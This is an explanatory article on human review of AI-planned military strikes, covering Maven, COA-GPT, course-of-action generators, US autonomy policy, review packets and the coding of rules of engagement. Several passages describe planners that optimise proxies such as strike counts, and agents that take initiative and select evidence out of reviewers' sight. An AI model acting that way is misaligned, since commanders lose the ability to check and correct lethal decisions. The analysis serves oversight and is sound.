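# Human review of AI-planned military actions before they are carried out

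## What is reviewed, by whom and when

In human review of AI-planned military actions, people approve, change or reject actions proposed by an AI planning system before anyone carries them out. The system draws on material such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and reports from units in the field. It may propose a single target, such as a building, or match that target to a weapon. It may also propose a whole course of action, which is one complete option for carrying out a mission, including who does what, where, when and with which means. The US military's main platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System.

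Suppose a brigade has to keep enemy fuel from reaching the front for two weeks. A planning system might offer three courses of action: bomb the fuel depot, crater the road out of it with artillery, or hit the tanker trucks one by one with drones. These differ in the munitions they use, the danger to people living nearby and the chance of success. Someone has to decide whether any of them should happen. The reviewer is the person or staff cell that examines the proposal; the commander with the authority to approve it may be someone else. The review packet is everything the reviewer sees about the proposal, including its sources, their age, the estimated harm and the alternatives.

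A planning system leaves a human decision between the proposal and the strike. This distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, though the two share much of their technology and people often confuse them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The operator's last required decision comes before the weapon has selected its target, so the operator can judge an area, a time window and a kind of target, but not the particular truck that the weapon will hit. With a planning system, a reviewer can examine that truck and whatever is parked next to it before the strike.

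### The targeting cycle and its reviewers

Targeting is the work of choosing what to strike, matching a means to it and checking the result. US joint doctrine has long set it out as a cycle of six steps, and NATO uses a close variant. In the case of the fuel depot it would run roughly like this:

1. **The commander sets objectives.** Here, no fuel to the front for two weeks, perhaps with guidance on what to leave standing. There is nothing to review yet, but every later check on the mission refers back to this step.
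2. **Analysts develop the target.** They work out what the site is, what it does for the enemy and what stands around it. Two reviews follow. Other intelligence analysts check the evidence behind the identification, which the doctrine calls vetting. Targeting officers, with a legal adviser, then check that the site fits the objectives, the law and the commander's orders, which is validation.
3. **Targeting officers match a weapon to the target.** They choose the munition, the fuze and the direction of attack, and estimate the harm to civilians. The legal adviser reviews the estimate.
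4. **The commander decides.** The staff present a ranked list of targets, and the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves it and assigns forces. This is the formal approval.
5. **Units plan and carry out the strike.** Aircrew or gunners check that the target is still where and what the packet described, and hold fire if it is not.
6. **Analysts assess the result.** Their findings feed the next round.

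A planning system can supply a draft at almost any of these steps, including a candidate site at step two, a weapon match at step three, a ranking at step four and a route at step five. "The human review" is therefore several reviews by several people, each of whom relies on the earlier reviewers. If the analysts at step two miss a mistake about what a building is, the commander at step four sees the building as a line on an approved list and has less reason to question it than the analysts had.

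How long this takes depends on the kind of target. Deliberate targeting takes days and covers targets that the staff know about in advance and that mostly stay put, such as depots, bridges and headquarters. US air planners, for instance, conventionally work on a cycle of about three days from the commander's guidance to the end of the flights, and analysts may have studied a fixed site for months before that. Different teams do the vetting, the validation and the harm estimate, and there is time to send a packet back with questions.

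Dynamic targeting deals with targets that move or appear unexpectedly, such as a missile launcher leaving its shelter or an unforeseen convoy. The staff have to find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage and assess the result, sometimes within minutes. The same kinds of people review the action, but together in one operations centre and almost at once. An analyst watching the live video confirms what the object is. A targeting officer picks an aircraft that is already in the air and runs a quick harm estimate. The legal adviser listens in and can object, and the senior officer on shift decides under authority that the commander delegated earlier. This process mostly omits the second look by people who did not make the first identification.

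Approvals can also become outdated before a unit acts on them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved a strike on the formation, and it is unclear whether that approval still covers attacks on single tanks thought to have belonged to it, or how far the commander would answer for them. The same problem arises with any plan that a unit carries out some time after a human approves it.

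### In, on and off the loop

Writers on military AI often classify systems by the human's role in the "loop" of decisions that ends in the use of force. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human off the loop, nobody takes part once the system is active. A ship's missile defences could work in any of these ways. An officer could press a key to launch each interceptor, the system could fire unless an officer stops it, or the crew could switch it on and turn to other work.

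These terms are more academic than official. Just Security matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The match is loose because the label depends on how people run a system as well as on what it can do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can execute the whole mission cycle by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human back in the loop. Examples of fully autonomous weapons are disputed. Just Security cites Russia's V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and hit a target with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center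 for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the V2U as the closest anyone has come but says nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

A planning system has a human in the loop by definition, because nothing happens until somebody approves the plan. An officer meets this standard whether they study the images for twenty minutes or click "approve" after three seconds.

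According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), the Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine to allow for a later move from actions that humans initiate to actions that AI initiates under human control. This is weak evidence, because the Chinese-language item relays a Western press report and Sputnik is a Russian state agency with an interest in the story. If the report is accurate, the reviewer's job would shift from authorizing actions before they begin to stopping AI-initiated ones when necessary.

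### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due in early September, but searches up to early December 2026 found no published revision, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

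The central requirement of the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean a human must approve every shot, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 reissue, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy. The 2023 directive does not use it either.

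There is also no agreed definition of "appropriate". Just Security notes that the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate in 2016, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. This reasoning has some merit, since a gun that defends a ship against missiles has seconds to act, while a strike on a depot allows more time. But the vagueness also means that a reviewer cannot determine from the text the minimum level of judgment the policy will accept.

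Other governments use different wording that is not much more exact, judging by a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. British defence policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

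The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area or else break off or ask an operator, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second, they check that the controls, doctrine and training have been shown to work, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or data.

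Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel (such as missiles and drones, but not people). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

Planning software falls mostly outside the directive, which expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that drafts courses of action for a staff looks like one of those. Just Security finds the status of such software unclear, and CSIS wants the definition widened to include software that selects targets. The directive does cover some planning functions. A semi-autonomous weapon system may cue potential targets to an operator or rank those already selected, provided that the operator decides what to engage. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the two senior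 reviews. A planning tool whose every proposal waits for human approval therefore seems to escape both reviews, whether it is classed as a non-weapon or as part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

The reviewer in an operations centre examines a single proposed action against a particular place at a particular time. The senior reviews would not replace this check, because in them three officials examine a type of weapon, twice in its lifetime.

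### Three questions and two kinds of confidence

What does that reviewer have to establish? The Department of Defense comes close to a list in its definition of an "unintended engagement", which includes unacceptable collateral damage "beyond those consistent with the law of war, ROE, and commander's intent". ROE are the rules of engagement. Put as questions about a proposed action:

- **Mission:** will this action help to achieve what the commander wants, at a cost the commander would accept?
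- **Law:** does it comply with the law of armed conflict, the international law that governs conduct in war?
- **Rules of engagement:** do the orders of the military's own chain of command allow this force, at this time and place, against this target, on this officer's authority?

An action can pass one of these checks and fail another. Bombing the fuel depot could be lawful and useful but still break the rules of engagement if only a higher headquarters may approve strikes that close to a border. It could also be lawful and permitted but pointless if the enemy has already emptied the tanks.

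Even with all three answers in hand, there are two different things a reviewer can be confident about. One is that this action is right. The other is that the system which proposed it is reliable, in the sense that the White House gives the word: able to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". Evidence for the first comes from the packet: the images, their dates, the harm estimate. Evidence for the second comes from tests and from the record of past proposals, and it holds only for conditions like those of the tests. (Diplomats use "confidence-building measures" for something else again, namely steps such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, with which states reassure one another.)

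A hypothetical example shows why checking a system's overall record cannot replace checking each proposed action. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals and 950 are right, which is reliable by most standards. A reviewer who approves everything because of that record will approve 50 wrong actions, since the record doesn't show which proposals are wrong. A second reviewer studies each packet, catches 40 of the 50 wrong proposals and mistakenly rejects 95 good ones. This reviewer approves 865 actions, of which 10 are wrong. The share of wrong actions among those approved falls from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent, but 95 opportunities are missed, some of which may have mattered a great deal to the troops waiting for them.

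Researchers call it automation bias when a reviewer relies on a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants, for example by following advice that is wrong. The reverse, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. A reviewer with calibrated trust relies on the software less when the weather, the terrain or the enemy's habits no longer resemble those in the tests.

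## What the system puts in front of the reviewer

A reviewer can allow for bad weather or old imagery only if the screen indicates them. What the screen shows depends on the software and on earlier choices by analysts and the software's designers. The Maven Smart System is the best public example of how these lead to a proposal.

### From sensor feed to strike order in Maven

To its users, Maven is mainly a map that draws on a great deal of data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and the number has grown considerably since. Analysts used to collect the video, radar data, intercepts and documents from separate systems, sometimes as paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates that they spent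 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it.

Suppose a drone films a truck on a road. A computer-vision model detects the truck, and Maven draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. An analyst should then confirm the label. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026, in a talk transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*. With three mouse clicks, the user turns the detection into a nominated target, which appears on a board with a column for each stage of the work. The software then ranks the aircraft and ground units that could strike the target, using criteria the user can set. The demonstration used the fit between munition and target, the time to reach the target, fuel and munitions. The top match was a unit called Stryker1, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target.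 The user picks a unit, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same feeds.

Stanley said this work once took hours and eight or nine separate systems. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 people were presumably moving data by hand. That work isn't worth keeping for its own sake, but each handover gave someone a chance to notice that a target looked wrong.

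Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions about all this data in plain English. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections over time, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, and suggest courses of action. One Maven tool analyses documents that users upload, and another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the models' job more modestly, as scanning and summarising relevant documents. Even summarising affects the review, because a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot tell what it omits.

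Accounts differ on how close these models come to choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. According to The New York Times (2026), however, Claude works with Maven to identify "points of interest" and does not directly create targets.

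The gap may be smaller than it looks. In 2022 the US Army used the same phrase for the potential targets it passed to Ukraine, to avoid implying that it was itself fighting Russia, as Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts in a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Those packages often held an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. On the busiest day the Army sent 267 of them, or about one every five and a half minutes around the clock. (Claude's own place in Maven is ending. The Pentagon told its vendors to remove it in 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.)

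### From a mission statement to ranked options

Maven's "course of action", as Stanley calls it, covers only which unit should hit a target that someone has already chosen. A staff planning a whole operation also has to decide what to attack, in what order and with which forces, and other software drafts answers to those questions.

COA-GPT is an early example with unusually full public details. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it at the US Army's research laboratory on versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The user supplied a one-sentence mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and position. Standing instructions added excerpts from military doctrine and a template. Each option needed a name, a strategy summary, and one command for every friendly unit, either to advance to a point and fight whatever it met or to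 attack a particular enemy unit.

The template also required the model to explain why its plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable. Every option therefore came with an argument in its favour, written by the same model that produced it.

The human saw a map with arrows and the plan's name and summary, and could type corrections. The experiment used two rounds of corrections with fixed wording. One was for both aviation units to engage the enemy's aircraft. The other was for a scout to hold one bridge and for most of the remaining force to split into two groups and advance on the enemy's artillery.

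Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT's plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with a force attacking across a river. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because its units kept to their opening orders, while the human could redirect units throughout.

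The score did not account for civilians, so a high-scoring plan could have badly harmed people living near the bridges. The simulation ran only after the human had given final approval, so the human approved the arrows and the summary without seeing the predicted losses.

Newer generators produce far more options. In DASH-2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment, two vendors' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Breaking Defense (2025) put the speed at about 400 times the human rate, but quoted Major General Robert Claude as saying that not all the options were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. One system's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before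 a possible fix. At that rate, 90 of 300 options would be flawed in ways that a quick look might miss. No staff will read 300 options for each problem, so the ranking or filtering largely determines which ones a human considers.

This doesn't make human drafts safer. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, DASH-3, the best system produced options in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. The comparison somewhat favors the machines because it sets the best of them against typical human performance, but Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that at least one AI tool made fewer errors than the humans. A reviewer has to apply a broader test than "viable and tactically valid," one that includes the law and the rules of engagement.

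A South Korean design would automate more of the staff's reasoning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes that a language model read the order from higher headquarters and extract the unit's tasks, including those the order only implies. An order to take a hill, for example, may imply securing the road to it. Other models map the terrain, the weather and the enemy, and use the enemy's doctrine and the shape of the ground to estimate where unseen units are. The system then generates options, simulates each one against the enemy's most likely plan, and ranks them on criteria such as probability of success, expected damage and reliability.

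A mistake near the start of this chain affects everything after it. If the model misreads the order, all the options may serve the wrong aim, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Park and colleagues therefore say that mission analysis needs more precision than any other step. They also want the interface to justify each predicted outcome and show the phase at which a plan gains or loses its advantage. However, an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Their paper describes an architecture and reports no test of a working system.

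### How the display shapes the decision

Two aircraft might be able to reach the truck on the road, one in 4 minutes with a large bomb and the other in 9 minutes with a small missile. The software would list the bomb first if it ranked them by time, but the missile first if it ranked them by expected harm to people nearby. Public descriptions of Maven's ranking mention time, distance, fuel and munitions but not civilian harm. CSIS describes data on civilian populations as part of the same interface, so a careful user may well see that the bomb would put more people at risk. But that user would then have to overrule the top recommendation, which a user in a hurry can just accept.

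A display can easily hide uncertainty, because a yellow box looks just as definite around a water tanker that the software has mistaken for a missile launcher as it does around a real launcher. It is unclear from public accounts whether Maven shows a confidence figure beside the box. The Korean design shows uncertainty on its map of the enemy by using solid lines for units that someone has observed and dashed lines for those the software has inferred. The distinction matters because detectors can be inaccurate. Kraus notes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The same review quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions.

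The age of the data can be just as hard to see. On 28 February 2026 the United States struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, that was still listed in its targeting records as part of a naval base. According to The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti points out that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt the target.

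But better labels would not have been enough, because a warning that users can click past works only if they have the time and inclination to stop. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that databases warned that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The alerts were inside the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting.

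### When software chooses the evidence

In these cases people at least designed the databases and decided what to record. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents go further and take over judgments that the human was supposed to make. An agent here is a language model that receives a goal, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and repeats until it reaches the goal. A commander might tell it that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which.

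Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, identifies four features that make agents both useful and risky here:

- **Initiative:** the agent can send another drone to look, or go ahead at a lower level of confidence, without asking anyone.
- **Interpretation:** it reconciles conflicting evidence, such as a video of four vehicles and a patrol's report of "a small convoy".
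- **Goal-directedness:** it breaks a broad order into smaller aims and changes their priority as events unfold.
- **Memory:** past observations alter how it handles new ones, so two situations that look identical to a human may produce different proposals.

Davidovic argues that people want human judgment in the use of force for reasons such as safety and responsibility, and that to serve any of these purposes, the judgment must at least help explain why a strike happened. Which building gets hit depends largely on how someone gathered and interpreted the data. If an agent did that work, the human approval at the end explains very little. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

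Davidovic argues by analogy that even when a human makes the final decision, what the system showed that person may explain a mistake better than the person's approval does. In the analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. To explain the mistake, we would look at what the officer left out, because the prosecutor's signature would explain little. Davidovic also argues that human judgment during development and testing is not enough, because it is too remote from the eventual strike. People also could not monitor the agent in real time by themselves, because it does too much too quickly. Another AI system would have to do the monitoring and some of the interpreting.

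The analogy seems right about where the error lies, but the officer in it is human. Commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected, and if that disqualified their judgment, few commanders could ever be said to have exercised judgment. According to Albergotti, human analysts caused this kind of failure at Minab. Davidovic can reply that an agent's selections are more opaque, and that a commander can ask an analyst why a report is missing and hold that analyst responsible. This difference is real, but its size depends on the system. Courts partly remedy selective evidence through disclosure rules and a defence lawyer who looks for the alibi. Similarly, a reviewer who can open the reports that the agent discarded, or order a new drone flight, can reject a proposal on evidence that the agent did not choose.

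Such checks are feasible for a fuel depot that a staff has studied for days, but often not for a convoy that will be out of reach in four minutes, and in that case Davidovic's argument is hard to answer. It is unclear how many militaries already work this way. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management platform sold by Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon calls for agents in battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

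### What a sound review packet contains

A sound packet therefore has to give the reviewer a way to disagree with it. The table below shows an example packet for a hypothetical strike, with the reason for including each item.

| Item | Invented example | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep shells from reaching the enemy's artillery | A strike can succeed and still not help the mission |
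| Target | A building recorded as a munitions store | "Recorded as" separates the database entry from the fact |
| Identification | Score of 0.92 for "munitions store" | Shows that the label is an inference, and how strong a one |
| Sources and their dates | Target database entry; latest imagery 40 days old | The building's use may have changed, and several reports may all repeat one old entry |
| Contrary evidence | None found; search covered the target database only | "None found" means little unless the reviewer knows where someone looked |
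| Proposed action | Air strike at 14:00, when the first aircraft is free | Shows whether the timing serves the mission or only convenience |
| Civilian harm | Estimated deaths 2, range 0 to 9 | The estimate of 2 alone would hide the possibility of 9 |
| Alternative | The same strike at 03:00 the next morning, range 0 to 1 | Without it, the choice looks like 14:00 or nothing |
| Authority | The officer who may approve this strike, and under which order | The reviewer may have to send it higher |
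| Processing record | Which software and people selected, changed or discarded evidence | Lets the reviewer check the selection against the original reports |

Some of these entries raise further questions. A range of 0 to 9 is hard to use unless the packet also gives the probability that the true figure falls inside it. The estimates also depend on who is nearby at the time of the strike. A strike at 03:00 is safer if the neighbouring buildings are workshops, because the workers have gone home. But if they are flats, the residents would be in bed, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a range of 0 to 1.

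Reviewers need to be most careful with the 0.92 score, because a tired reviewer could easily misread it as a 92 percent chance that the target is lawful. The score measures how well the image fits the patterns the classifier has learned to associate with a label. It can be read as the probability that the image shows a munitions store only if, in tests under similar conditions, about 92 of every 100 images scoring about 0.92 showed one.

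The share of flagged buildings that are munitions stores also depends on how common such stores are. Suppose 0.92 is instead the software's general accuracy, meaning it correctly labels 92 percent of munitions stores and 92 percent of other buildings. In a district of 1,000 buildings, 50 of them munitions stores, it would flag 46 of the stores and wrongly flag 76 of the other 950 buildings. Only 46 of the 122 flagged buildings, or 38 percent, would be munitions stores.

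The age of the image also matters. Suppose the score is a well-tested probability, but there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has emptied or converted the store in the past 40 days. The chance that it still holds munitions is then 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83 percent.

None of these figures is the probability that the strike is lawful. Even if the building is certainly full of shells, attacking it may be illegal because of the harm to civilians, and a building with no munitions may still be a lawful target if, say, the enemy has put a headquarters there. The reviewer also needs to know what the building might be if the label is wrong. The remaining 0.08 could stand for an empty warehouse or a school, so the packet should list the other labels the software considered and their scores.

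## Checking a plan against the mission and the rules of engagement

According to the packet for the munitions store, the purpose of the strike is to keep shells from reaching the enemy's artillery. In the mission check, the reviewer asks whether the strike would achieve that and how much it would set back the commander's other aims. The reviewer judges both against the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve and how things should stand at the end. Commanders write one so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation. Here it might read: "Keep the enemy's guns from supporting an attack before the 20th. Keep the main road open for our own advance. Give the townspeople no reason to leave."

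### From the explosion back to the intent

The reviewer can check whether destroying the building (the action) would leave fewer shells at the guns (the effect) and so prevent the guns from supporting an attack before the 20th (the objective). If the gunners already have two weeks' worth of shells beside them, losing the store won't matter by then. If they draw on four stores, losing one may only make some truck journeys longer.

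A lesser action might also be enough, such as cratering the loading yard with a smaller bomb, because the gunners can't use shells that can't leave the store. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a model set of rules for any country to adapt, lists an order to disable a target rather than destroy it among the limits a commander may impose.

The strike also has drawbacks for the reviewer's own side. An aircraft over the store at 14:00 cannot help troops who come under fire at 14:05. A building full of shells may explode violently enough to close the main road. If analysts have been following trucks from the store to find the guns, they can no longer do so after the strike.

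Even a lawful strike can have consequences beyond the battle, such as angering a country whose support a peace settlement needs, splitting a coalition, or losing the cooperation of informants. Summers explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) that under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a separate policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers points out that no fixed rule settles whether a force should strike, which makes that decision hard to give to software.

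### When the planner counts the wrong thing

A planning system needs a measurable goal. Whether the guns can still support an attack is hard to measure, but the targets struck are easy to count, so a designer or a hurried planner may use that count in place of the real aim. Researchers call such a substitute a proxy.

Suppose the aircraft available can make twelve attacks in one night, and the enemy's guns fire 600 shells a day. One plan is to bomb twelve roadside dumps holding 100 shells each, which destroys 1,200 shells, or two days' fire. Another is to use all twelve attacks on the rail yard where the shells arrive and two bridges beyond it. Deliveries then fall from 600 shells a day to 150 for ten days, which keeps 4,500 shells from the guns. Software that ranks plans by targets struck will rank the first plan higher because it hits twelve targets instead of three, although the second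 does almost four times as much for the mission.

Counting shells instead of targets would fix that ranking, but one of the two bridges carries the main road that the commander wants open. The software has no information about the road, so with the shell count it recommends cutting it. A reviewer who has read the commander's intent can ask for a version that spares the bridge.

Real headquarters describe their systems by such counts. General Michael Kurilla, the former head of US Central Command, said the command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", as ABC 17 News reported during the 2026 war with Iran. Kurilla was describing capacity and didn't present the number as the goal, and there is no public evidence that Maven ranks plans by it. Still, a headquarters can report strikes every morning, while it may take weeks to learn whether they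 are working. Strike counts are therefore a proxy, as was COA-GPT's score in the StarCraft experiment.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) treats this as a question of alignment, meaning how closely a system's objectives and outputs match what its commanders intend. The paper proposes passing a system if extensive testing finds no violations of certain constraints, but concedes that complete assurance is arguably impossible. Such a test would probably not have caught the plan to bomb the dumps, which violates no constraint but accomplishes little.

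### What the rules of engagement contain

Rules of engagement are mostly secret. The fullest public American text is the unclassified part of the 2005 standing rules, which the US Army reprints in its *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020). According to the handbook, the rules can be stricter than the law because they also reflect political aims and operational limits. A government may forbid a lawful weapon because of world opinion, or a lawful attack because it might provoke a wider war.

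Anyone who turns rules of engagement into software has to know how to treat actions the rules don't address. Under the US standing rules, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for higher approval. Under Cole and colleagues' rules, commanders must assume they have no authority for an unaddressed action beyond self-defence. If a program finds no rule about unobserved artillery fire, for example, it should return "permitted" under the US rules and "prohibited" under Cole and colleagues'.

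The rules next determine what makes someone or something a target, which can be either conduct or status. For conduct, the US text defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent force against them. Using force to impede the forces' mission is also a hostile act, and threatening to do so is also hostile intent. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate, and the decision depends on all the facts known at the time. For status, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or too wounded or sick to fight. The munitions store belongs to an army that the reviewer's side has declared hostile, so attacking it doesn't require evidence of hostile intent.

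Rules of engagement also commonly require positive identification, which generally means reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. They can specify how that identification must be made. Under the model rules of Cole and colleagues, a commander can require that someone see the target, either directly or through binoculars, or that it be identified by a set number of other means, such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals, or where a vehicle came from and how it has behaved.

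A no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals. A restricted list typically names places that they may attack only under conditions, such as a power station they may disable but not destroy. Under the model checklist of Cole and colleagues, an attack ends if its target is on either list. Geographic rules can confine attacks to a stated area, keep units out of a country's airspace, or set a minimum distance from a border.

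Finally, the rules divide authority. In the US system, the president, the defense secretary or a combatant commander (such as the head of Central Command) must approve certain measures, and lower commanders can use most other measures to add restrictions. Cole and colleagues let a senior commander "retain" a rule, so that nobody below may use it without that commander's specific approval. Lower commanders can make the rules they receive stricter but not looser.

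### Which conditions software can check

Computers are suited to much of this checking. Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, suggests programming rules of engagement into AI systems as permitted zones, lists of authorized tasks, time checks and advance permissions for particular targets. The rules could also require a system to flag anything unexpected and its operator to refer the matter up the chain of command. *Policy Cards* (2025) gives an example of machine-readable rules for an assistant that plans coalition drone missions. The rules forbid the assistant from launching attacks by itself. They also require target designations to be referred to a higher level, safeguards against conflicts with friendly forces, and a log of overrides that cannot be altered.

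Such rules work best in a separate program that sits between the AI model and the actions it attempts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems in Military Command and Control* (2026) describes checkers that block a forbidden action at the moment the model tries to carry it out. Relying on the model to follow the rules itself is weaker, because its output varies from run to run and a tester can only promise compliance with some stated probability. A 99 percent compliance rate could mean ten violations in 1,000 proposals. According to the paper, a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the properties a checker can prove, so the checker should enforce the outer limits on what the system may do.

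The table sorts the conditions by how much of the work software can do.

| Condition | What software can do | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Compare the coordinates with the permitted area | Whether the coordinates belong to the right building |
| No-strike and restricted lists | Search the current lists | Whether a place that should be on a list is missing |
| Age of the data | Subtract the date of collection from the date of the strike | Whether this kind of target could have changed since then |
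| Approval level | Match the estimated harm to the officer with authority | Whether the estimate is believable |
| Positive identification | Count the required sources and means | Whether the sources are independent and justify reasonable certainty |
| Hostile intent | Report speed, distance, weapons and responses to warnings | What the person means to do |
| Changed situation | Flag events that someone thought to list in advance | Whether the reasons for the plan still hold |

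Even the checks in the easy rows depend on accurate records. A program checking the Minab school against its outdated database entry would have found no discrepancy. The rules also go out of date, and they can change quickly in the first days of an operation. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* advises military lawyers to check regularly that they haven't missed a message. For the pocket cards that summarize the rules for troops, it recommends an "as of" date or a new colour of card for each version. Software needs an equivalent way to identify the current version, or it will apply outdated rules.

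### When a judgment becomes a threshold

A rule about hostile intent can lose some of its meaning when it is coded. Cole and colleagues say that hostile intent requires both capability and intention. They list indicators, such as aiming a weapon or closing to firing range, but warn that no checklist of indicators is conclusive. They also recommend drawing out evidence by asking questions, giving warnings, placing barriers or changing course. At a road checkpoint, for example, soldiers use signs, lights and tire strips partly to see how a driver responds.

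*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes ten coded rules for a language model running checkpoint security. One forbids violent force unless hostile intent is "confirmed by sensor evidence". A sensor can confirm that a car is travelling at 70 kilometres an hour, but not that its driver intends to attack. Under another rule, the system falls back on defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. This is a sensible default, but it only works if something first recognizes the ambiguity. A third rule requires an attempt at de-escalation before force. The US standing rules ask for that only "when time and circumstances permit", but the coded rule has no such exception, so the system would have to attempt de-escalation even with someone who was already shooting.

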